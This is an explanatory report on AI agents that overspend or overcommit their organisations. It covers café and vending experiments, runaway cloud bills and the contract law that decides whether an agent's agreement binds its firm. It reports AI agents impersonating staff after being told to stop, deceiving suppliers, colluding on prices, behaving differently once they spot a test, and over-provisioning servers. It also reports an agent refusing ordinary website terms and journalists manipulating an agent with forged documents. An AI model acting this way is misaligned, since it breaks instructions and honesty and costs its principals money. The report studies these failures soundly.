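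Bigger context windows won't necessarily solve this. In Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench study from early 2025, every model had runs that went off course, for instance because the agent forgot orders or wrongly believed a delivery had arrived. The Decoder reports that these breakdowns occurred regardless of the size of the context window. The models in that study are now old, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed losing track of a task over longer contexts as a weakness. In research on shared command allowances, Heng found that most teams of agents went over an allowance even when they could see the live count.

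Mona also broke a direct instruction that had nothing to do with money. The agent had been emailing Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, Mona sent another email under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The instruction may no longer have been in the agent's context, or Mona may have read it as covering only the names it had already used. Either explanation should worry a company that plans to rely on instructions such as "don't sign anything longer than a year".

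### Persuasion in the office shop

Anthropic's employees soon found that they could talk Claudius into giving them better deals. In the first phase, it handed out numerous discount codes over the messaging app Slack and gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

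Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led the shop's agents to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That quality is good in an assistant with one user, but a purchasing agent talks to suppliers as well as to its own organisation, and being nice to suppliers can cost the organisation money.

Seymour Cash was supposed to impose discipline. Its rules required CEO approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the full price, not just part of it. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many.

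Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. If a company has one copy of a model approve another copy's decisions, the same arguments are likely to convince both.

Approval rules also depend on the agent knowing who has authority. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed the employee, then confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the position. The people overseeing the experiment had to restore Cash to the job.

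### The onion contract

In the same phase, a product engineer asked Claudius whether it would consider a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash loved the idea, researched wholesale suppliers and proposed these terms:

- The contract covers 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260.
- The engineer buys the onions directly in January.
- If onions then cost more than $0.65, the shop pays the engineer the difference. If they cost less, the engineer pays the shop.

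Settling in cash had turned a question about buying onions into a bet on their price, and the shop would never have owned any. The $260 was also a poor measure of the shop's risk, because the terms set no maximum on what it could owe. Every ten-cent rise in the price per pound would have cost the shop another $40, so it would have owed $260 at $1.30 and $540 at $2.

Neither agent saw a problem, and both were ready to go ahead. Then another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

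The existing controls would not have prevented the deal. It needed the CEO's approval, but the CEO had designed it. The missing payment interface made no difference either, because nothing was due until January. A colleague stopped the contract only because they happened to be following the conversation and knew an obscure law about onions. When agents negotiate with suppliers by email, there usually isn't a knowledgeable colleague following along.

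Anthropic does not mention any rule about which kinds of contract the agents could make, so this case belongs with those in which nobody stated a limit. Cash withdrew before the deal was concluded, so the commitment drift was zero. The amount at stake was small, but the same reasoning would have applied equally to 400,000 pounds.

### Two newsroom trials

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking the shop's agent, Claudius, so the company handed it to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's account, nearly 70 journalists took part. They twice convinced the agent to cut all its prices to zero, first with an appeal to ideology and then with forged board documents that suspended its AI supervisor's authority.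 Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away after they arrived. It ended more than $1,000 in the red.

This comes closest to real commitment drift of anything in Project Vend. The goods arrived, somebody had to pay for them, and the forged documents removed the supervisor whose job was to say no. Claudius may also have broken a stated spending limit. It did if the loss took the balance below $0 and its prompt in the newsroom still said that the business went bankrupt below that amount.

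The test was harsh, because dozens of people were trying to break a system to which Anthropic had added no new defences. Most suppliers are not trying to break a customer's agent. But a supplier with a quota to meet only has to succeed once, and has a stronger financial motive than the journalists did.

Vendo did better at *Fortune*. One editor used an AI model to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused. It also refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, responded that he was relieved illegal goods weren't that easy to get, which suggests that the letter asked for something Vendo would have refused anyway. A forged letter requesting $5,000 of ordinary office chairs would have better tested whether the agent can recognise false authority.

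### Negotiation between agents

Laboratory studies of negotiation can separate broken limits from poor bargains more clearly, because the researchers know what each agent was allowed to pay. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget and had them negotiate with seller agents over real consumer products. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budgets, which is a clear case of commitment drift. Others stayed within budget but paid more than the normal retail price, which is a poor bargain. Some models also consistently got better deals than others, so an organisation with a weaker agent may lose money to one with a stronger agent even if both agents stay within their limits.

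Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, another 2025 experiment, simulated a whole market in which customer agents searched for businesses, messaged them and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search worked perfectly. But every model tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so answering quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Accepting the first offer is just a poor bargain if it is within budget, but it would become commitment drift if the terms included, say, a three-year minimum that the buyer hadn't been told to avoid.

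Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran a far larger competition, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. PYMNTS reports that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones, whose counterparts often walked away. The winner reasoned carefully before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another high scorer manipulated opposing agents into revealing their negotiating positions.

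That last tactic creates a problem for anyone who writes a spending limit into an agent's instructions, because the agent needs to know the limit to respect it but can then reveal it to the seller. Suppose a buyer may pay up to $10,000 and the seller would accept $7,000. If the seller extracts the limit, it can ask for $10,000 and probably get it. The company then pays $3,000 more than it needed to, even though the agent stayed within its limit.

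The competition's reported results cover the quality of the deals but not how often agents broke their limits. The best evidence on how 2026 models bargain comes from Andon Labs' simulations, which measure something different from both.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Project Vend's second phase was much more successful than its first, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic used newer models, but it also rewrote the instructions, gave Claudius better search and a customer database, and let it see what it had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure, checking prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

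Vending-Bench 2, the current version of Andon Labs' simulation, allows a fairer comparison because every model faces the same task. Each starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists complications including hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final money balance, averaged over several runs. The balances below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

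| Older model | Balance | Newer model | Balance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | +50% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | +16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | +2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | −17% |

Newer models usually earn more, but not always. The differences in the two Claude comparisons could easily be noise, because Andon Labs puts the uncertainty on Opus 5's result at about $2,100 either way. The best model on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

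More importantly, a bank balance measures business skill, not obedience. An agent that profited from an unauthorised deal would score well. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real company would still owe money for those goods, so a healthy balance could hide a growing debt.

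Some simulated agents also made agreements that no sensible owner would want. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries, but such an agreement wouldn't show up in a measure of commitment drift in dollars. The three models tested in September didn't collude, which is encouraging, but they played only four competitive games.

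Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, came only twelfth. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recognised the simulation and had even read the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Small orders help avoid overcommitting, but an agent that is cautious because it has spotted a test may be less cautious with a real supplier.

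That is less of a concern when the money is real. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five real businesses each, with $1,000 and a debit card per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. The average loss, calculated from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, was about $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. The largest single loss was $503, so no business lost more than its starting capital. However, the businesses had traded for barely three days, and the results don't show whether any agent had agreed to costs that would fall due later.

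GPT-6.2 Astra "won" without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. The same refusal would have prevented the three-year contract for the support tool, but it would also have left the company without a support tool, since practically every online service requires the buyer to accept terms.

Better models should help most where the agent misjudged something it could have found out. A more competent agent would check for a stove before buying 120 eggs, and would notice that a contract with no maximum loss is unusual for a snack shop. It might also ask whether the manager really wanted a three-year term. But even a much more capable agent couldn't work out a $5,000 limit that nobody had written down or told it about. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* reached a similar conclusion about its simulated wealth manager.

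Limits therefore need to be written down, but that isn't enough, because buyers in the negotiation study exceeded budgets they had been given in writing. A direct test would give several generations of models the same purchasing job, with and without a stated limit, and count how often each exceeds what the owner intended. The shop experiments don't do this, because they changed the instructions along with the models or measured only profit.

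Mona's café is still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the agent costs at least as much as the café takes in, without counting ingredients such as eggs.

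## How metered services run up debts without a purchase decision

The cost of running an agent like Mona is usually metered, so the bill grows with use. Cloud servers, storage and paid APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another's service) are mostly billed the same way. A company accepts the provider's terms once, often years before it has any agents, and each use after that adds to what it owes. An agent can therefore run up a large debt without deciding to buy anything.

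### From a technical action to a bill

Suppose a company lets an agent analyse customer data in its cloud account, and expects this to cost at most $500 in a month. The agent has a credential, a digital key that the provider accepts as the company's own. At 6 pm on Friday it uses the key to start ten servers, each costing $5 an hour. Within minutes the servers are running and the provider is recording their use, so the company owes another $50 every hour.

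Spending passes $500 at 4 am on Saturday, but the provider takes time to price and total the usage records. If that takes 24 hours, the company's billing page doesn't show $500 until 4 am on Sunday, when the provider emails the finance manager an alert. The manager reads it on Monday morning and calls an engineer, who shuts down the servers at 10 am. By then the company owes $3,200.

A simple formula gives the excess:

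overshoot ≈ spending rate × (detection delay + response time)

Here the overshoot is $50 × (24 + 30), or $2,700. The final bill is roughly the alert threshold plus the overshoot, so the threshold has to be at least $2,700 below the most the company is willing to pay. Lowering the threshold reduces the bill, but even an alert set at the first dollar could not have kept this one to $500.

The 24-hour delay is realistic. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, cost data at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can be up to 24 hours late. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the creation of a server within minutes, so a company can quickly find out what its agent has started but may have to wait a day to see the cost.

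Alerts based on the activity log shorten the detection delay but not the response time. In the invented case, an alert at 6:05 pm on Friday would have saved nothing if nobody had read it until Monday.

### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked the administrators to help it join, according to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The agent said its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories (shared stores of code), so it asked an administrator to register for it.

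The agent seems to have had no comparable restriction on renting servers, as InfoQ reports that the operator had given it full access to AWS. It decided it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, along with some smaller services and load balancers, which spread traffic between servers. It planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Any one of the five servers had enough nominal bandwidth for that speed, and the community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the job.

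The speed was also too high for DN42, where most members use small rented servers. According to Lan Tian's account, members who want to scan the network usually announce it first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

The agent then made the problem worse by repeatedly reapplying its deployment template, a file that lists everything AWS should create. Each time, it duplicated the servers and services it already had. This resembles the duplicate laptop order, except that every copy keeps costing money until someone deletes it.

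The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, or roughly $272 an hour. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, but a company can't count on a provider to do that.

The average of $272 an hour probably understates how fast the agent was spending by the end. If it had created one identical copy every hour for 24 hours, each copy would have had to cost about $22 an hour to reach the same total, and the 24 copies running in the last hour would have cost about $522. Stopping the agent after 12 hours would then have limited the bill to about $1,700, roughly a quarter of the total. When an agent keeps adding servers, the formula should use the rate during the delay, which can be much higher than the rate when spending first passed the limit.

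This case calls for caution. The bill apparently became public when the operator asked DN42 members for donations towards it, and one member had thought the agent's first message looked like a scam. Members also toyed with the agent and may have caused some of the cost. One of Lan Tian's headings is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving the cloud, which providers often charge for). The operator also seems to have been a private individual, not a company with a finance department, though a finance department that relied on AWS's cost data would have faced the same delay.

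### The reconciliation loop

A second case involves a much larger organisation, where charges built up much faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a global financial-services provider used to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked missing data. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions, because it could write to the company's billing databases as well as read them.

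Churchill, who runs a company that uses agents, attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A security news site covered the report under a headline about the case, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nobody has named the company that was billed, so outsiders can't check the bill.

The figures imply an average price of no more than about $3.30 per call and a rate of at least four calls a second. A language model call at that price usually involves a lot of text and takes more than a quarter of a second, so many calls presumably ran at once. That would fit Churchill's description of a "recursive" loop, in which one attempt at a correction sets off others.

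At $50,000 an hour, a 24-hour delay would have cost $1.2 million. Somebody evidently noticed much sooner, perhaps because the loop disrupted transactions. An agent stuck in a similar loop that disrupted nothing could have run much longer.

No attacker was involved, and the agent was doing its assigned job. Churchill blames the company for never defining the agent's limits and for letting it retry when a tool failed. That diagnosis fits the retry loops Khan found in open-source agent projects.

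### Why a budget alert is not a cap

A budget alert sends a message when recorded spending passes a chosen figure, while a cap stops the service. Cloud customers often set up an alert and think they have a cap, partly because providers call the feature a "budget".

Celikkanat, in *AWS Budgets' Multi-Hour Delay Fails to Catch Rapid Bedrock Cost Spikes*, gives the example of a customer who sets a $100 alert for Bedrock, the AWS service that provides language models, and wakes up to a $2,300 bill. Celikkanat says these alerts can be delayed by eight hours or more. Speed (2026), in *Bedrock and a hard place*, reports that a reader of *The Register* ran up $30,141.33 in charges in April 2026 while trying out Claude Opus through Bedrock, despite using AWS's more sophisticated tool for detecting unusual costs.

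AWS can also act automatically when a budget passes its threshold, for example by tightening permissions. This cuts the response time in the formula to almost nothing because no person has to step in. InfoQ points out that the action still depends on delayed cost data, so the detection delay stays the same. At DN42's average rate, an eight-hour delay would still have cost about $2,200.

Google sets spending caps for its Gemini models, but a 2026 case exposed a serious weakness in them. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget alert set at A$10 and woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* explains that months earlier, Davies had published a small web service that held an API key. An outsider ran up the bill by finding the service's public address and sending more than 60,000 requests,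 which Google's own software signed with Davies's key.

Google had charged A$10,000 to the card by the time Davies received the alert the next morning. Another A$15,000 went through while he was talking to support staff.

Davies's account began with a cap of $2,000. (The $1,400 in the article's headline is probably the same figure converted from Australian dollars.) When spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier, with a cap of between $20,000 and $100,000. An account that qualifies for this upgrade passes $1,000 before it can reach $2,000, so the lower cap would stop its spending only if the upgrade came late.

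Google eventually waived the charge, but other customers had the same problem. AIChief reports that Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, received a bill of about A$17,000 for unauthorised calls while believing a $250 cap was in place. Google had automatically raised that cap too.

An agent inside the company could unintentionally exploit the same weakness. If a retry loop takes the account past $1,000, the provider may mistake the extra usage for business growth and raise the account's limit.

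Automatic increases keep a provider from cutting a company off at $2,000 when its app suddenly becomes popular. Hard caps can also cut off service by mistake if the provider's figures are wrong. In July 2026 an AWS error showed some customers inflated estimates of what they would owe, including $1.7 billion for a developer who normally paid about $5 a month. nocode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards* argues that automatic budget actions were the greater danger, because they could have shut down working systems in response to the false figures. For a hospital booking system, an unnecessary shutdown might well be worse than an extra $5,000 on the bill, but for an agent running an experiment it is probably the lesser harm.

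Microsoft's Azure cloud has offered cost-limited accounts to some subscribers, but customers have complained that they can't get the same limit on ordinary accounts. A company that needs a firm ceiling should check whether a provider's "cap" stops the service, how old the data behind it is, and whether the provider can raise it without asking.

A spending cap may work perfectly but cover the wrong charges. An agent can spend money on the model it runs on and on whatever it starts with its tools. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a vendor of controls for agents, points out that the DN42 bill was for cloud infrastructure, so a limit on calls to the model provider would not have covered it. Similarly, a cloud budget may not cover a model that the company pays for through a separate account.

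### Debts that continue after use stops

The charges described so far were all pay-as-you-go, so they stopped growing once the use stopped. The AWS Marketplace listing *OpenClaw*, for a package that runs AI agents, has typical terms. The customer pays by the hour and can cancel at any time, and the subscription has no end date.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the metered use. A server that an agent has started keeps running after the agent shuts down, unless somebody has arranged otherwise. The engineer in the invented case had to shut down ten servers, because closing the agent's chat window would have achieved little.

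It is also easy to miss a cost in the OpenClaw listing. The software fee is $0.13 an hour whether the server has four virtual processors or 64, but AWS charges separately for the server itself. An agent that compared only the listed fees would see no reason to choose the smaller server.

With reserved capacity, the customer instead promises to pay for a certain amount of computing, typically for one or three years, in return for a lower price. It owes the money whether or not it uses the computing.

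Suppose a company runs ten servers that cost $1 an hour each, and asks an agent to reduce its cloud bill. The agent finds that a three-year commitment would lower the price to $0.60, and accepts.

| | Pay-as-you-go | Three-year commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly bill | $7,300 | $4,380 |
| Owed on the first day | $0 | $157,680 |
| Total if the project ends after six months | $43,800 | $157,680 |
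| Total if the project lasts three years | $262,800 | $157,680 |

The commitment is cheaper if the company needs the servers for about 22 months or more. The agent may have made a sensible choice, but it has committed the company to $157,680 when the manager only asked it to save money.

This is like the support tool's three-year contract, except that the monthly bill falls by 40% when the company takes on the debt, so a budget alert never fires. The overshoot formula doesn't apply either, and detecting the debt within five minutes helps only if the provider lets the customer cancel.

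Large customers often promise to spend at least a certain amount with a provider in return for a discount across many services. An agent that cuts usage below that amount can leave the company paying for services it doesn't use. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million in a year, and an agent deletes unused servers until the year's usage comes to $700,000. The company still owes the remaining $300,000. If the agent has also moved some of the work to another provider, the company pays for that work twice.

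### Whether this is just poor cloud management

Many engineers would object that none of this is new, because people have left servers running, published keys and misread cloud prices for as long as cloud services have existed. Willison (2024) described a case that involved no AI. Maciej Pocwierz created an empty storage area on AWS, and its name happened to match a placeholder in a widely used piece of software. The storage area received 100 million requests in a day. Vonng reports in *Cloud Dark Forest* that the bill had exceeded $1,300 when Pocwierz checked it two days after creating the storage area.

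Amazon itself is a more recent example. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes the overspending to choosing an expensive model by default and leaving the guardrails off. A cheaper Claude model would have cost a third as much. Amazon said such cases were isolated and it was still learning. The cloud-cost expert Corey Quinn had little sympathy, given that Amazon earns more than $180 billion a quarter.

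InfoQ makes the strongest version of the argument, concluding that existing controls would have blocked the requests behind both the DN42 incident and a second one. In the second, a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had taken permanent keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock. The agency had meant to use only Haiku, a cheap model, but its keys gave access to all the Claude models. AWS has for years let companies forbid whole families of expensive servers or models in a given account.

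In the DN42 case, a rule against large servers would have blocked the agent's first deployment, and the operator would have learned of the problem for free. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who publicised the agency's case, goes slightly too far in arguing that an agent limited to small servers "caps its own damage", because an agent that keeps reapplying a template can start a great many small servers. The company therefore also needs to limit their number.

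The argument works less well for the reconciliation loop. Nothing in Churchill's account suggests that any single call was forbidden. The agent apparently needed to make calls like these to do its job, and ordinary permission to make one call also allows 15,000. Narrower permissions could have protected the billing databases, but preventing the $50,000 cost would have required a limit on the number or total cost of calls. That is a different control from the one that would have stopped the DN42 agent, but it is also old technology, so the case still supports a broader form of the objection.

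Permissions may block a request without preventing the charge for it. AWS refused requests to Pocwierz's storage area but charged for them anyway. An Amazon representative later agreed that this policy was wrong.

How quickly charges build up also matters. The table below gives average rates for five cases, including two more in which outsiders made the charges. AIChief reports that Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, received a Google bill of $10,138 for about 30 minutes of use. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers warned that stolen access to language models has sometimes cost companies more than $100,000 in a day.

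| Case | Who ran up the bill | Average rate per hour | Time to spend $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DN42 | Operator's own agent | $272 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Three-person agency | Outsiders | $583 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Worst cases of stolen model access | Outsiders | More than $4,100 | Less than 15 minutes |
| Prentus | Outsiders | About $20,300 | 3 minutes |
| Reconciliation loop | Company's own agent | At least $50,000 | 72 seconds or less |

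These cases show that a person who checks spending once a day, or even once an hour, can be far too late. But they made the news, so they are no guide to what usually happens.

Ordinary programs can run up charges this fast too. One with a bug can call an expensive service thousands of times a minute, and most of the outsiders in the table probably used ordinary programs. Unlike those programs, an agent chooses what to start. A colleague can read a conventional deployment script before an engineer runs it and ask why it needs five servers with 48 processors each. The DN42 agent wrote that specification itself and had the access to carry it out, so nobody had to see it first.

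InfoQ reports that DN42's members banned the agent and made a rule that only real people could take part. The agent's operator, however, concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

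## When an agent's agreement binds the organisation

A company whose agent starts too many cloud servers can rarely argue that it never agreed to pay for them, because it accepted the provider's terms when it opened the account. A company has more grounds to dispute a new contract that its agent accepted. In the support example, the office manager would have accepted up to $6,000 for a trial, but the agent committed the company to $54,000 over three years.

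The company would probably have to honour that contract, although no court seems to have decided a case quite like this one. The outcome depends on whether a contract exists, whose act created it, what authority the agent had, and what the vendor knew about any limits. The rules below are mainly American.

### Whether a contract exists

Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the definition is broad enough to cover automated supply-chain purchasing. The paper concludes that AI agents can probably enter into binding transactions for their users.

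Under Section 14 of the Act, in the version given in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. If the vendor's checkout page processes orders automatically, the support purchase involved two electronic agents. The agent could also have formed a contract by agreeing terms by email with a salesperson. In either case, showing that no employee saw the contract would not help the company.

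The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce, in 15 U.S.C. 7001(h). A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left other law to settle when the software's action counts as the company's.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. However, a model law has no force until a country enacts it. More than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce by then, but that did not commit them to the new one. A company therefore has to check which law governs each contract, which is often the law the vendor chose in its terms.

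The ordinary requirements of contract law still apply under all of these rules. UETA also applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out, but that is seldom in doubt when one party orders through the other's website.

The company might do better by disputing a particular term. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* separates whether an agent could act at all from whether the transaction amounted to assent to particular terms. American courts generally enforce online terms if the website gave reasonable notice of them and the buyer clearly agreed. A tick box next to a link to the terms is usually enough. If the vendor had put the three-year minimum on a page that the checkout never linked to, the company might be bound by the contract but not by the minimum.

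It is less clear whether showing terms to software counts as showing them to its user. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* raises this doubt about consumer law, where retailers often have to disclose information such as cancellation rights. A business buyer has a weaker case for arguing that it never saw the terms, because people who tick "I agree" without reading are normally bound, and an agent could at least have read the whole document.

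### Whose act it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In the support case, the vendor would point to the company's card and email address. The drafters say in their official comments that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which they describe as a tool.

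A security procedure can show that the order came from the company's agent rather than an impostor, but not that anyone at the company wanted a three-year contract. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* explains that merchants rarely had to separate these points before. When a logged-in user clicks "buy", the merchant assumes the purchase is authorised because the action, the account and the person are closely linked. When an agent places the order, the account still belongs to the company, but no person chose the contract.

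Under Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, if the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution, so an organisation could not avoid it just by saying it never expected its agent to sign a three-year contract.

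UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the Model Law that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not have to know about each operation. Here, the factors point to the company, which chose the agent, gave it a card and would have used the product.

However, UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution from liability and leaves in place agency law, which governs when one person can act for another. It also notes that the person using a system may be acting on someone else's behalf. A court could therefore treat the click as the office manager's own and then ask whether an office manager can commit the company to $54,000. The vendor wrote the three-year term, so it would struggle to claim that it thought this was a $1,500 purchase.

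### The tool account

One way to analyse the purchase is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does is its user's own act. UNCITRAL takes this view of automated systems, which it describes as tools with no independent will or legal personality. It avoided the word "decision" in Article 5 in case that implied otherwise.

American agency law starts from a similar position. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, in which computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this account, the company ticked the box itself, using the agent as a tool.

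Courts held companies responsible for their computers' actions long before language models existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated. The court blamed the insurer's staff, reasoning that the computer had only done what they programmed it to do.

That reasoning fits a modern agent less well, since nobody programmed the support agent to choose a three-year plan. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that an AI agent can no longer be accurately described as a machine that simply responds to its programming. These agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information, and they must use discretion to carry out open-ended instructions.

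Kolt is right about the technology, but if an agent is hard to predict, that is a reason to place the risk on the company that chose to use it, not to let the company out of the contract. The vendor had no say in that choice and couldn't see the agent's instructions. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output.

The tool account is simple but crude, because it puts a company that told its agent to accept only monthly plans in the same position as one that set no limit. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), preferred agency law partly because it offers a principled way to separate the contracts that should bind the user from those that shouldn't.

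### The agency account

Agency law was written for people who act for another person or organisation (the principal), such as an employee who buys supplies for a shop. When this law is applied to software by analogy, whether an AI agent's agreement binds the organisation depends on the agent's authority, which can be actual or apparent.

Actual authority is the power a principal gives an agent, expressly or by implication, to bind the principal. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a boss hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 pm and tells them to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the boss set no price limit and a reasonable person could have made the same choice.

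Implied authority can extend to quite different kinds of commitment. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite, a court found that agents' authority to recruit and hire workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote location included authority to arrange the workers' housing and transport.

An organisation can therefore suffer commitment drift even when its agent stays within its actual authority. A human manager with Mona's broad instructions for the café would clearly have had authority to order napkins, and ordering 6,000 of them might show only poor judgement. A principal who grants broad discretion and later regrets it still has to honour the agent's reasonable acts.

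Kolt stresses that instructions are nearly always open to interpretation. Under the Restatement, a human agent has to interpret reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. The office manager's request to "find" a product might cover subscribing for a month. It would be hard to read it as covering a $54,000 contract without asking first, so the support agent probably lacked actual authority.

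The test depends partly on what the agent believed about its instructions, and Kolt notes that researchers don't yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows". A court could avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood. The company would still need to prove what it told the agent, which may be difficult if it kept no record.

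If the agent lacked actual authority, the vendor would rely on apparent authority, the power to bind that a counterparty reasonably infers from the organisation's own conduct. The company gave the agent a working card and an email address, which supports that inference. The inference would be stronger if the company had also paid for earlier purchases from the same vendor without complaint. An agent can't create apparent authority merely by saying it is allowed to sign.

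The rule protects vendors from principals who would disown bad deals while keeping good ones. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could do this, other businesses could never rely on agents. Principals would then lose the main benefit of having an agent, which is that someone else can deal on their behalf.

Desai and Riedl nevertheless think it is a mistake to equate software with human agents. Software can't agree to anything, whereas a human agent agrees to act for the principal. Human agents also have reason to fear liability. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a human agent with permission to spend $100 spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50 personally, which an AI agent couldn't do because it has no money of its own.

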